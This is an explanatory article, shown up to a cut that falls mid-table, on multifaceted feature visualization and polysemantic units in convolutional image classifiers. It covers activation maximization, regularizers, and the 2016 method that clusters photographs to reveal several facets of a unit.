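# Multifaceted feature visualization and early evidence of polysemantic units in convolutional networks

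## Convolutional networks, their units and the images that excite them

Multifaceted feature visualization is a method for showing the different kinds of picture that excite a single unit of an image-recognizing neural network. Such a network is a program made of many small calculating elements, called units or artificial neurons, that together turn the pixels of a photograph into a guess at what it shows. Training, rather than a designer, determines what most of these units respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards, often by looking for a picture that represents what a unit detects.

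A single picture cannot show everything that some units detect. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, take as their first example the "grocery store" unit of a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The unit has to give a high value both for rows of fruit and vegetables and for a storefront, which share hardly any colours or shapes. A picture of stacked oranges or of a façade across a parking lot would correctly show something the unit detects, but either one alone would mislead, and a blend of the two would not look like a grocery store.

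A facet is one of the visibly different types of image that excite the same unit. The facets of the grocery store unit clearly belong together, because people chose the label and know that shops have an inside and an outside. Most units have no label. If one of them responds to seemingly unrelated things, it may detect several concepts (later researchers call such a unit polysemantic) or one shared feature that people have overlooked.

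### From pixels to activations

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. The network that Nguyen and colleagues studied takes in an image of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. These pass through a series of layers, each of which calculates a new list of numbers from the output of the layer before it. Each number in the list comes from one unit and is called that unit's activation for the image. To calculate it, the unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and, in every layer but the last, replaces a negative result with zero. An image "excites" a unit if it produces a high activation in that unit.

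Each filter in a convolutional layer is a small set of weights that the network applies to one patch after another across the whole input. This produces a grid of activations, one for each position, called a channel. Because the weights are the same at every position, a channel that responds to a dark vertical edge at the top left of the picture also responds to that edge at the bottom right. Researchers usually treat the whole channel as one unit, whether they measure its activation at a single position or at all of them.

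An activation's receptive field is the part of the photograph that can influence it. In the first layer this is a tiny patch, large enough for an edge or a spot of colour. Each further convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions of the previous one, so the receptive fields grow, and by the fifth layer they cover enough of the picture for a unit to respond to a face. The fully connected layers come after the convolutional ones. Each of their units takes input from every activation in the layer before, so its receptive field is the entire picture. It gives one number per image instead of a grid.

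The weights start out random. During training, the network processes labelled photographs, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that the right class scores higher. The gradient determines the direction of the shift. It lists, for each adjustable number, how fast the result would change if that number changed a little. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate the gradient, works backwards from the output through the layers.

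The same procedure can also compute how a unit's activation depends on the image. Write a(x) for the activation of some unit when the network processes image x. The gradient ∂a/∂x has one entry for each of the 154,587 colour values in the image, and a positive entry means that raising this value slightly would raise the unit's activation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the field, explains that here the weights stay fixed and the image changes, whereas training changes the weights.

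### ImageNet and CaffeNet

The labelled photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of images organized by the nouns in an electronic dictionary. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the subset that became the standard test for image classifiers. It has 1,000 classes. The version used since 2012 has 1,281,167 training photographs, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. Another 50,000 photographs, 50 per class, form the validation set, which researchers keep out of training and use to check the trained classifier. Some classes are narrow, such as the 120 dog breeds, and others are broad, such as "grocery store" and "restaurant".

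The ImageNet team sought variety within each class. They queried several image search engines, translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to widen the range of results, and then paid people online to confirm that each picture contained the intended object. The instructions encouraged these workers to accept pictures regardless of clutter or the number of objects in the scene. A unit that must score high for every photograph in such a class will almost inevitably have multiple facets.

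Each photograph has exactly one label, even if it shows several things that have their own classes. A photograph of artichokes on shop shelves, for example, could be labelled "artichoke" or "grocery store", but not both. Partly for this reason, success is usually measured by the top-5 error, the share of photographs whose label is not among the network's five guesses.

The network was CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. A University of Toronto team won the 2012 ImageNet challenge with AlexNet, a convolutional network that had an error of 16.4% against 26.2% for the runner-up. Russakovsky and colleagues call that year a turning point for the field. BAIR, the Berkeley research group that distributes the Caffe software, describes its CaffeNet as AlexNet with a minor variation. CaffeNet applies pooling before normalization, while AlexNet applies them in the reverse order. Pooling shrinks a channel's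 grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, and normalization rescales activations relative to those of nearby channels.

CaffeNet has eight layers with weights:

| Layer | Type | Units |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | convolutional | 96 channels |
| conv2 | convolutional | 256 channels |
| conv3 | convolutional | 384 channels |
| conv4 | convolutional | 384 channels |
| conv5 | convolutional | 256 channels, each a grid of 13 by 13 |
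| fc6 | fully connected | 4,096 |
| fc7 | fully connected | 4,096 |
| fc8 | fully connected | 1,000, one per class |

A final step, the softmax, converts the 1,000 activations of fc8 into probabilities that add up to one. People assigned meanings only to the fc8 units. The others are hidden units, which training adjusts in whatever way helps fc8 predict the correct labels. An image's layer code is the list of activations it produces in one layer, which for fc6 is 4,096 numbers.

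Nguyen and colleagues report a top-5 error of 20.1% for their network, meaning that its five highest-ranked labels omitted the correct one for about one photograph in five. They compare this with 18.2% for a single AlexNet network (the winning entry of 2012 averaged several) and consider the difference inconsequential, which seems fair for studying what units detect. Still, the 2016 findings come from a rather weak classifier, since the winning entry of 2013 had already reached 11.7%.

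### Photographs that excite a unit, and pictures made to excite it

Researchers have two established ways to find out what a unit responds to, which *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) calls dataset-centric and network-centric. In the dataset-centric approach, they run a large collection of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and look at the photographs with the highest values, called the unit's top-activating images. The network-centric approach needs no photographs. Instead, a computer synthesizes an image by changing pixels step by step along the gradient until the unit's activation is high, a method called activation maximization. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) still describes the interpretation of single neurons as a choice between searching a given set of inputs and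 generating a new one, and by then researchers were also applying both approaches to language models.

Top-activating images have the advantage of being real, and anyone can see when a unit's top images are all of dogs. But this does not show which part of the photographs matters, since dogs tend to appear with grass, collars and owners, and a unit that responded to any of these might have much the same top images. The search is also limited to images in the dataset, and the 2019 survey points out that many informative images may not exist in a dataset because the space of possible images is so vast.

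Researchers customarily showed only the nine images that activated a unit most, and the survey warns that these may reflect just one of the many types of feature that the unit prefers. Nine photographs are about one in 142,000 of the 1,281,167 in the training set. If a unit responds slightly more strongly to human faces than to lions' faces, human faces will fill all nine places, and the lions will not appear even though they may excite the unit nearly as much. A facet can also be missed if the set contains few photographs of it.

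A synthesized image isn't limited to what is in the collection, and it can leave out anything that doesn't raise the activation, such as the grass and the owners. But it is only one image, so if the unit has several facets, it will show one of them or a mixture.

### The assumption of one feature per unit

Both practices fit best with the idea that a unit detects one thing. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the visualization techniques of their day were based on this assumption. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), which criticizes the idea that single units stand for human concepts, says activation maximization helped popularize that idea.

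Yosinski and colleagues built a tool that displays every layer's activations live as a person moves in front of a webcam. With it they found channels in conv4 and conv5 that responded to text, flowers, fruit and faces. ImageNet has no class for faces or text, so the network apparently learned these detectors because they help it recognize the classes ImageNet does have. The researchers had expected the representation to be spread across many channels and were surprised that so much of it was in individual ones.

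*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, raised an earlier and more radical doubt. Let φ(x) be the layer code of image x, and let eᵢ be a list with a one in place i and zeros everywhere else. The product ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ is then the activation of unit i, and the unit's top-activating images are those that maximize it. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random list v, which makes the product an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the units in the layer. There is no particular reason for such a mixture to mean anything, yet the images that maximized it, first with handwritten digits, seemed to share a theme just as often as those for single units. The researchers concluded that single units are no better than random mixtures for inspecting what a layer represents. However, the comparison relies on people looking at short rows of pictures, in which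 they easily find themes, so the result may reflect a weakness in the test as much as in the units.

Nguyen and colleagues rely on two other findings when they say that high-level neurons are known to be multifaceted. One is from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), in which Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded neurons in eight epilepsy patients, who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, while the patients looked at pictures on a laptop. A neuron in one patient's right anterior hippocampus fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and her written name, but not for other images of Catwoman. No visual feature could connect a photograph of a face to a string of letters, so the researchers inferred that the neuron responded to something abstract, the person's identity.

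This precedent is weaker than it looks in one respect, because the stimuli differ greatly in appearance but all belong to one concept, like the produce and the storefront. A less famous result in the same paper is closer to the harder problem. Of 132 recorded signals that responded to at least one picture, 51 responded consistently to different views of a particular person, building, animal or object, and eight of these did so for two different individuals, or for an individual and an object. Only two of the eight came from single nerve cells. The other six combined signals from more than one cell, so their double response may reflect two neighbours with different preferences. Quian Quiroga and colleagues nevertheless warned, with good reason, against concluding that each neuron codes for exactly one thing. A session had time for only about ninety pictures, and if so small a sample contains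 something that excites a given cell, the cell probably responds to other things that it was not shown.

The other finding comes from an artificial network that Nguyen and colleagues later used, taking the trained weights from Yosinski and colleagues. Channel 151 of conv5 responds to faces. Using a live display, Yosinski and colleagues found that it responds to the face of a cat and to the faces of lions in a photograph, and that it keeps responding when the scale, pose or lighting changes. Its top nine training photographs all show human faces, so those photographs alone would have suggested that it detects only human faces.

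A single description covers this channel's responses too, since it detects faces, whether of people or animals. The same paper reports a stranger case, which Nguyen and colleagues do not cite in this context. Channel 2 of conv5 responds most strongly to dog faces, and its top nine photographs contain no flowers. But when Yosinski and colleagues pointed the camera at a cat on a flowered blanket, the channel responded to the flowers. Some of the images synthesized for the channel also partly showed this response. Yosinski and colleagues did not say what, if anything, a dog's face and a printed flower have in common.

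## Why a single synthesized image hides what else excites a unit

Activation maximization looks for the one image that excites a unit most. As before, a(x) is the activation for image x, here of unit j in layer l. R(x) is a regularizer, in this case a penalty that grows as the image departs from what photographs normally look like. Nguyen and colleagues define the unit's preferred image as

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)],

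where "arg max" means the image x for which the expression in brackets has its largest value. The answer is a single image by definition, whether one kind of photograph excites the unit or twenty.

For a class unit, a(x) is normally the fc8 activation, not the softmax probability computed from it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose the activation because an image can also raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the other 999. They also tried maximizing the probability and got less distinct images. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports the same experience but suggests that the softmax may simply make the search harder. However, maximizing the activation doesn't prevent other units from responding too. According to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, an image made for the "hartebeest" unit will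 probably also excite the "impala" unit because the two antelopes look alike.

### Climbing the gradient from noise

Nobody can try every possible image, so a program improves one image gradually. It usually starts with random pixel values, which look like the static on an untuned television. The program changes every colour value slightly along the gradient ∂a/∂x, calculates the gradient again for the new image and repeats the step. If ε₁ and ε₂ are small numbers that set the size of the steps, one round is

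xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a/∂xₜ − ε₂ ∂R/∂xₜ.

Researchers call this gradient ascent because each step goes uphill. A few hundred steps are usually enough. Yosinski and colleagues drop the last term. Their program takes a step along the gradient and then applies an operation r, such as a slight blur, to the whole image: x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x), where η is the step size. This allows corrections that don't correspond to any penalty R.

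Without a regularizer, the synthesized image is usually unrecognizable. The 2019 survey shows an image that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper but that looks to a person like coloured noise. There are two proposed explanations, neither of them settled. Yosinski and colleagues suspect the first layer. The five conv1 edge detectors for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five that respond to the finest patterns. For both groups to matter to a conv2 unit, its weights for the fine-pattern detectors have to be larger. Backpropagation uses the same weights in reverse, so changes in fine detail raise the activation most effectively. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of the problem to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, since both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

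### What the regularizers do

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). Their only constraint on the image was a fixed norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), which they enforced by rescaling the image after every step to the average norm of the training examples. Without this constraint, the program could raise many units' activations just by making the image more intense. When Simonyan and colleagues applied the technique to ImageNet classes, they replaced the constraint with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared pixel values.

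Two further penalties came from a different task. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to reconstruct a photograph from its layer code alone, but many unnatural images fit the same code. Their α-norm penalty raises each pixel value (measured from the average) to the power α (they chose 6) and adds up the results. Doubling a value multiplies its penalty by 64, compared with 4 if the values were squared, so the α-norm penalizes extreme values heavily while barely affecting moderate ones.

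Their other penalty, total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. If d₁ and d₂ are a pixel's differences from its right-hand and lower neighbours, the penalty is the sum of (d₁² + d₂²)^(β/2) over all pixels. Suppose a row of pixels goes from 0 to 1. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 whether the change happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 0.1. With β = 2, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 0.1 for the ten steps, so it favours gradual transitions. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in their reconstructions, while β = 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

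Gaussian blur, which Yosinski and colleagues used, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. This removes fine noise, but also sharp edges that belong in the picture. Jitter instead shifts the image by a small random number of pixels before each step, so a pattern that excites the unit only in one exact alignment is unlikely to survive. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, combined jitter with a limit on pixel values and total variation, and applied all three to activation maximization. They credit jitter to Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), whose Google blog post *Inceptionism* made such pictures popular.

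Some evidence suggests that these corrections make images easier for people to understand, although it comes from reconstructed photographs rather than preferred images. In their 2015 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi showed 13 people pairs of reconstructions made with no, weak or strong regularization and asked which was easier to understand. Some regularization was always better than none, and strong regularization was clearly best for the deepest layers. Nguyen and colleagues compared activation maximization methods by eye and found that total variation worked equally well with or without jitter. Blur worked as well if they combined it with jitter and reduced it gradually.

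Many of these techniques are still used. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) applies total variation, jitter, gradient blurring and a limit on extreme values to a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

These regularizers concern contrast and smoothness and contain no information about facets, so they don't favour a turtle over a diver if both are smooth and naturally coloured. According to the 2019 survey, such methods only match the local statistics of natural images, or how nearby pixels relate to each other. People also choose the regularization settings by looking at the results. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that gave recognizable pictures in different styles. This is sensible if the aim is a legible picture, but it could favour settings that make a unit appear to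 detect one clear thing.

### How several facets end up as one picture

Maximizing a unit's activation finds only the image that excites it most. If the best picture of one facet gives an activation of 4 and the best picture of another gives 3.9, x* shows only the first facet, just as it would if the other gave zero. *Feature Visualization* makes the same point, noting that optimization generally produces a single extreme example, while a dataset includes photographs that excite a unit strongly, moderately or hardly at all.

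Gradient ascent may not find the image that excites the unit most. It uses only the slope at the current image, and it stops at any local maximum, an image that no small change can improve. The starting images that lead to the same local maximum form its basin of attraction. If two facets have separate maxima, the ascent will usually reach the one with the wider basin, even if the other is higher.

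When Nguyen and colleagues started the ascent for the "bell pepper" unit from a photograph of a stuffed or cut-open pepper, it seemed to arrive at a whole pepper. They suggest one reason may be that whole peppers, which are more common in the training photographs, have a larger basin with steeper slopes towards it. Other explanations also fit. For example, the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, in which case there was no second facet to find. The width of a basin also depends on the method. *Feature Visualization* notes that transforming the gradient, for instance by blurring it, doesn't move the maxima but can stretch or shrink the basins around them. Two researchers using slightly different programs could therefore get different facets of the same unit.

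Starting from random noise does not steer the picture toward any particular facet. Simonyan and colleagues instead started every picture from an image of zeros, which represents the average of the training photographs. That start is just as neutral between the facets, and repeating the procedure would produce the same picture each time.

Different parts of an image can also develop towards different facets. Yosinski and colleagues point out that the gradient is rarely zero for any pixel, so even areas the main object doesn't need fill with patterns that slightly increase the activation. If the noise in one corner resembles the skin of a green pepper and the noise in another resembles the skin of a red one, gradient ascent can strengthen both. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar problem for the "ostrich" unit. Each step intensifies the ostriches already in the picture and also starts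 new fragments, such as additional heads, and the gradient does not separate these changes. They propose that different areas of an image drift towards fragments of different facets, which produces the inappropriate mixtures of colours, scales and viewpoints in earlier preferred images.

Such mixtures do exist. Simonyan and colleagues note in a caption that each of their images combines different aspects of a class's appearance. In their 2015 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi call the preferred images of class units "fragmented and scrambled", although parts of the right object were easy to identify. But they attribute this to the units' tolerance of changes in pose and of partly hidden objects, and a unit with only one facet could tolerate such disorder too. Some combinations are not mixtures of facets. Mordvintsev and colleagues' synthesized images of dumbbells always included a muscular arm,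 probably because the training photographs showed someone lifting the dumbbells.

The diffusion experiments provide a recent example that is just as hard to interpret. For one channel, Szokalski and Modrzejewski obtained a jumble of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, while the photographs and paintings that excited it all showed animals, including dogs, cats and bears. The synthesized image reached an activation of 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal operation. Synthesized images can far exceed the usual activations without mixing facets, so this high value is not evidence of a mixture. When the same researchers maximized a feature that they had isolated with an additional network and that seemed to respond only to diagonal compositions, it reached 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4.

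### Nine random starts in 2009

A single search finds only one maximum, and repeating it from different noise may not find others. Erhan and colleagues tried this in the paper that introduced the technique. Their networks had three hidden layers and learned without labels, some from 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and others from 100,000 natural image patches of 12 by 12 pixels. For each unit, they started from nine random images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar final activations.

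The result surprised them, because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the image and could easily have many separate maxima. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or units in these networks tend to be "unimodal", with one dominant maximum.

Nguyen and colleagues write that different random starts usually yielded the same picture in the 2009 experiment, and the 2019 survey says something similar. Both omit the most important limit of this finding, which is that the search no longer converged on a single result when Erhan and colleagues tested patches of 20 by 20 pixels. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because digits and tiny patches are so simple. They thought it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a deep unit as images grew larger, though they hoped that convolutional networks would help. An input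 to CaffeNet contains almost 390 times as many numbers as a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, so the 2009 experiment cannot establish what happens in a network of that size, and Erhan and colleagues did not claim that it could.

Another experiment in the same paper hints that activation maximization missed some of the variety in what excites a unit. One of the two types of network could also generate images, so Erhan and colleagues fixed a unit in its second layer at its maximum value and let the network generate digits. For each unit, the digits seemed to be of one or two kinds, and their average looked like a digit or like two digits on top of each other. The rest of the network also influences what it generates, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem, but it is still an early sign that some units have more than one facet.

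In networks trained on photographs, repeating the search from different random starts seems to produce variations on one theme, such as several wheels, more readily than separate facets, such as a storefront and a shelf of oranges. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi showed pictures from four random starts for each of several units. The pictures differed in geometry and style, but all four for one unit resembled a vehicle wheel. Yosinski and colleagues also used several starts per unit and found more variation in higher layers, with a large increase between conv5 and fc6. They picked their examples by hand to show this diversity, so the examples can't tell us how often it occurs.

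For a unit with several maxima, Erhan and colleagues considered averaging the pictures, keeping the one with the highest activation, or displaying them all. In most of their figures, they showed only the picture with the highest activation out of nine. That was reasonable if all nine looked alike, but doing it routinely would discard weaker facets even when the search had found them.

### Why nine photographs can miss the same facet

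The nine real photographs that activate a unit most strongly can also leave out a weaker facet, as with the human and lion faces. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for separating the concepts in a unit, collects the image regions with the highest activations and notes that a larger collection covers a broader range of activations and may capture more of the concepts. However, some of the photographs that activate the unit more weakly may have little to do with what it normally contributes to the network.

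Agreement between the preferred image and the nine photographs is only weak evidence that the image shows everything that excites the unit, because both methods favour whatever excites it most. The 2019 survey describes a method from later in 2016 that used a separate image-generating network to make much more realistic pictures. These pictures had limited diversity and resembled the top nine photographs for the same unit. The similarity is good evidence about the strongest facet, but a weaker facet could be missing from both sets.

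### A turtle, a diver and two kinds of unit

How the unit combines what it detects determines whether a better starting image can reveal the missing facet. The following example uses invented numbers, but its subject comes from a real fc6 unit whose synthesized images looked to Nguyen and colleagues like a turtle combined with a scuba diver.

Suppose that every image has two match scores between 0 and 1, s₁ for how well it shows a turtle and s₂ for how well it shows a diver. A sum-like unit adds them up:

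a = 6·s₁ + 5·s₂ − 2.

A max-like unit uses only the stronger of the two:

a = max(6·s₁, 5·s₂) − 2.

| Image | Sum-like unit | Max-like unit |
|---|---|---|
| turtle only (s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0) | 4 | 4 |
| diver only (s₁ = 0, s₂ = 1) | 3 | 3 |
| both (s₁ = 1, s₂ = 1) | 9 | 4 |
| neither (s₁ = 0, s₂ = 0) | −2 | −2 |

Both units have the same values on photographs that show only a turtle or only a diver, so no number of these photographs is enough to tell the units apart. The diver can also easily be missing from a display of top photographs. A turtle photograph with s₁ above 5/6 gives a value above 3, the maximum for a diver alone, so nine such photographs are enough to keep every picture of a diver without a turtle out of the display.

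For the sum-like unit, raising s₁ or s₂ always increases the activation, whatever the image already contains. Gradient ascent from noise therefore produces a hybrid with an activation of 9. Starting from a perfect turtle gives the same result, because adding a diver raises the activation from 4 to 9, and a perfect diver gains a turtle in the same way. As long as an image can match both patterns at once, ascent from any starting image reaches this hybrid, which is the only maximum and may not resemble any photograph in the dataset.

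For the max-like unit, only the larger term affects the activation. If an image has s₁ = 0.2 and s₂ = 0.5, the terms are 1.2 and 2.5, so the ascent improves the diver until s₂ reaches 1 and then stops. At that point, small changes to s₁ have no effect, because the turtle term would have to exceed 5 to change the activation. An image with s₁ = 0.5 and s₂ = 0.2 becomes a turtle instead. The turtle and the diver are separate local maxima, and the starting image determines which one the ascent reaches.

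Random starts may still fail to find both. Noise looks about equally unlike a turtle and a diver, so suppose that both scores always lie between 0.09 and 0.10. The turtle term is then at least 0.54 and the diver term at most 0.50, so every random start produces a turtle. Even when random starts produce nine identical pictures, as in the 2009 experiment, a second resting point may still exist that none of the starts was close enough to reach.

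Each unit in CaffeNet adds up weighted inputs, so a unit that receives a turtle signal and a diver signal directly, both with positive weights, will be sum-like. A unit can also be max-like if an earlier layer computes part of the result. The larger of two numbers u and v equals v plus the positive part of u − v, and a hidden unit that replaces negative values with zero can compute that positive part. Training could produce either arrangement, or something in between.

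The choice of starting image can therefore separate the facets of a max-like unit, but not those of a sum-like unit. This matters for multifaceted feature visualization, the 2016 method, because it starts from averages of similar photographs instead of noise. Gradient ascent from an average of diver photographs would produce a diver for the max-like unit, but both a diver and a turtle for the sum-like unit.

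The reverse inference, from the pictures to the type of unit, is less safe. If every start leads to the same hybrid, the unit may be sum-like, or the hybrid may just have a very wide basin. If different starts give separate pictures, the regularizer may be responsible. Suppose it penalizes fitting two figures into one image, with R = 8·s₁·s₂. For the sum-like unit, the hybrid's total is then 9 − 8 = 1, less than the turtle's 4 or the diver's 3. Adding some diver to a perfect turtle now lowers the total, as does adding some turtle to a perfect diver, so both become resting points even though the unit still adds the two scores.

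## The 2016 method: one synthesized image per cluster of photographs

For a max-like unit, the starting image determines which facet appears, so one way to find other facets is to start from images that already resemble them. Nguyen and colleagues did this with averages of similar photographs. A year earlier, in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) had instead looked for the variety within a class by switching off parts of the network.

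### Switching off parts of the network

Wei and colleagues wanted to know how a network represents classes such as "orange" and "pool table", whose members come in very different styles. Their network had a similar structure to CaffeNet. For a class unit in such a network, the gradient is a chain of multiplications:

∂a/∂x = w · m₇ · W₇ · m₆ · W₆ · m₅ · ∂p/∂x.

Here w holds the class unit's weights, W₇ and W₆ hold the weights of fc7 and fc6, and p is the output of the last convolutional layer. Each m is a mask with a one for every unit that the current image excites and a zero for every other unit. A zero blocks the gradient through that unit. Normally the image determines the masks, but Wei and colleagues set some of them directly. They thought that earlier pictures of class units looked like composites because every route through the fully connected layers had been available at once.

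Later accounts of this work differ because they describe two separate experiments, and neither description is quite accurate. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the method masked the backward pathway and showed only two facets per class unit. *Feature Visualization* describes it as clustering the activations of the training set and then optimizing for the centre of each cluster.

In one experiment, Wei and colleagues used random masks to imitate dropout, a training technique that sets a random half of the fc6 and fc7 activations to zero at each step. For each class, they compared two sets of masks and made pictures from two random starting images with each set. Changing the masks altered the pose, species, layout or scale of the object, while changing the starting image had less effect. This is the experiment that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

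The other experiment did involve clusters. A class unit's activation is a weighted sum of fc7 activations plus a constant, so if two fc7 codes both give "orange" the highest score, any average of the two does too. Wei and colleagues therefore treated a class as a region of fc7 codes and looked for "topics" in it with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each code as a sum of a few typical patterns. They then set m₇ to the units active in one topic, so that only those fc7 units could take part, and still maximized the class unit.

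The description in *Feature Visualization* better fits *mNeuron*, the software by Wei, Zhou and colleagues. It clusters the activations of the fully connected layers, picks the most active units in each cluster and searches for an image that maximizes the sum of those units' activations.

The method could also handle more than two facets. Wei and colleagues found six topics in a collection of 180 tomato photographs, and they used three styles of Angora cat to repaint the head of a Persian. A more serious drawback is that a picture made with half of fc7 switched off shows what activates an altered network, and it may activate the same class unit much less once the other half is back on. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the network unchanged and choosing only the starting image.

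### From 1,300 bell peppers to ten pictures

The algorithm takes a set of photographs and a number k, and returns k synthesized images. For a class unit, Nguyen and colleagues used every training photograph labeled with that class (about 1,300 for "bell pepper") and set k to 10.

First, the network processes each photograph and the program records its fc7 code. Comparing codes works better than comparing pixels, because two photographs of a green pepper can differ in almost every pixel if one pepper is further to the left, but their fc7 codes may still be similar.

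Principal component analysis (PCA) then reduces each code from 4,096 numbers to 50. It finds the direction along which the codes differ most, then the one at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. The 50 numbers are a photograph's positions along the first 50 directions, and PCA discards the smaller differences along the rest.

Another technique, t-SNE, reduces the 50 numbers to two, which place each photograph on a flat map. It tries to preserve similarities between the codes (MathWorks, 2019) by converting the distances between them into probabilities that two photographs are neighbours, then moving the points until the map gives roughly the same probabilities. Close neighbours on the map therefore tend to have similar codes. The distance between two far-apart groups means much less, and running t-SNE again from another random arrangement can produce a different map.

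K-means then divides the map into ten clusters. It places ten centres, assigns every photograph to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its photographs, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns ten clusters whether or not the photographs form ten natural groups. With 1,300 photographs of peppers, the average cluster has 130. One cluster has green peppers on a cutting board, another has yellow peppers, and a third has single red peppers against a white background.

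For each of the ten clusters, the program averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel. The result is a blur that keeps the rough arrangement of colours, perhaps a green patch on a brown one. The ten averages use 150 photographs, less than 12% of the class. Activation maximization then starts from each blur and changes it to increase the bell pepper unit's activation.

The clusters have no influence after that. The program maximizes the same quantity for all ten pictures, and that quantity includes nothing about cutting boards or yellow skin, so gradient ascent can leave the facet it started from.

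The clusters show how the network as a whole groups the photographs, and the bell pepper unit itself may distinguish fewer types. An fc7 code records everything that the fc7 units detect, including features that don't affect the bell pepper unit. If some fc7 units respond to cutting boards, for example, photographs with cutting boards can form their own cluster even if the bell pepper unit gives those fc7 units a weight of zero.

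Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune released their code with ten average images for each of two classes, "bell pepper" and "movie theater". They did not include the program that computes the averages, which they considered straightforward to write. Other researchers can rerun the last step for these two classes from the original starting images, but they have to rebuild the clustering.

### Choosing photographs for a hidden unit

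A hidden unit has no label to select photographs by, so Nguyen and colleagues ran the 50,000 validation photographs through the network, kept the 1,000 that activated the unit most (the top 2%), and applied the same algorithm to them. They took the codes from the unit's own layer instead of fc7. For a convolutional unit, they used patches the size of its receptive field, and each patch's code was the activations of all the layer's channels at one position (384 numbers in conv3).

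They also tried keeping between 0.05% and 0.3% of the photographs, or 25 to 150, and saw no improvement ("data not shown"). With the other settings unchanged, 25 photographs would be too few for ten separate averages of 15 photographs each.

The version of the method for class units selects photographs by their label, even if they barely excite the unit, while the version for hidden units selects them by how strongly they activate the unit, whatever they show. All ten clusters for the bell pepper unit must therefore show bell peppers, apart from labelling errors, but the clusters for an fc6 unit could show anything. If class units then appear to have one concept each and hidden units several, part of the difference may come from how the photographs were chosen.

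A fairer comparison would select photographs by activation in both cases, as Nguyen and colleagues did for some class units. But the validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so at least 950 of a class unit's top 1,000 must have a different label. This puts class units at a disadvantage, because most of the clusters then contain photographs of other things.

### Smoothing the image after every step

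Nguyen and colleagues used total variation and jitter as regularizers, as Mahendran and Vedaldi had, but they applied total variation as a separate step rather than subtracting it as a penalty. The program alternates between taking one step along the gradient to raise the activation and replacing the image with a smoother one that is still close to it. They found this method more flexible and its results slightly better.

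The smoothing is a standard method for removing noise from photographs. Getreuer (2012), in *Rudin–Osher–Fatemi Total Variation Denoising using Split Bregman*, explains how it works. Given an image f, the program looks for the image u that minimizes

TV(u) + (λ/2) · Σ(f − u)².

TV(u) is the total variation with β = 1, which allows sharp edges. The second term keeps u close to f, and a smaller λ allows more smoothing.

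Ordinary gradient steps have trouble with this problem because total variation has no derivative where neighbouring pixels are equal, and smoothing makes neighbouring pixels equal. The split Bregman algorithm avoids this by storing the differences between neighbouring pixels in a separate list, d, and alternating between two easier problems. With the image fixed, it shortens every difference in d by 1/γ, where γ is a constant, and sets any difference smaller than that to zero. With d fixed, it moves the image's actual differences towards those in d while keeping the image close to f. Another list, b, accumulates the remaining mismatch between d and the image's differences for use in the next round.

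Getreuer uses γ = 5, so 1/γ is 0.2. In the first round, a difference of 0.05, which is probably noise, becomes zero, and an edge of 1 becomes 0.8. The algorithm stores the missing 0.2 in b. If the edge in the image is still 1 in the next round, the algorithm adds the stored 0.2 to it and then subtracts 0.2 again, which returns the edge to its full height of 1. Nguyen and colleagues ran 100 such rounds after every gradient step.

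### Keeping the object in the centre

Activation maximization also tends to fill the image with repeated fragments, such as the additional ostrich heads. In preliminary experiments, for which they again showed no data, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heavy smoothing often leaves a single blurred object in the middle of the image. This gave them the idea for a second technique, center-biased regularization, which starts with such a blur and sharpens it from the centre outwards.

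The schedule has five phases:

| Phase | Gradient steps | λ | Step size | Size of the whole image | Area that changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.001 | 11 | 227 × 227 | patches near the centre |
| 2 | 150 | 0.08 | 6 | 272 × 272 | patches near the centre |
| 3 | 150 | 2 | 1 | 327 × 327 | patches near the centre |
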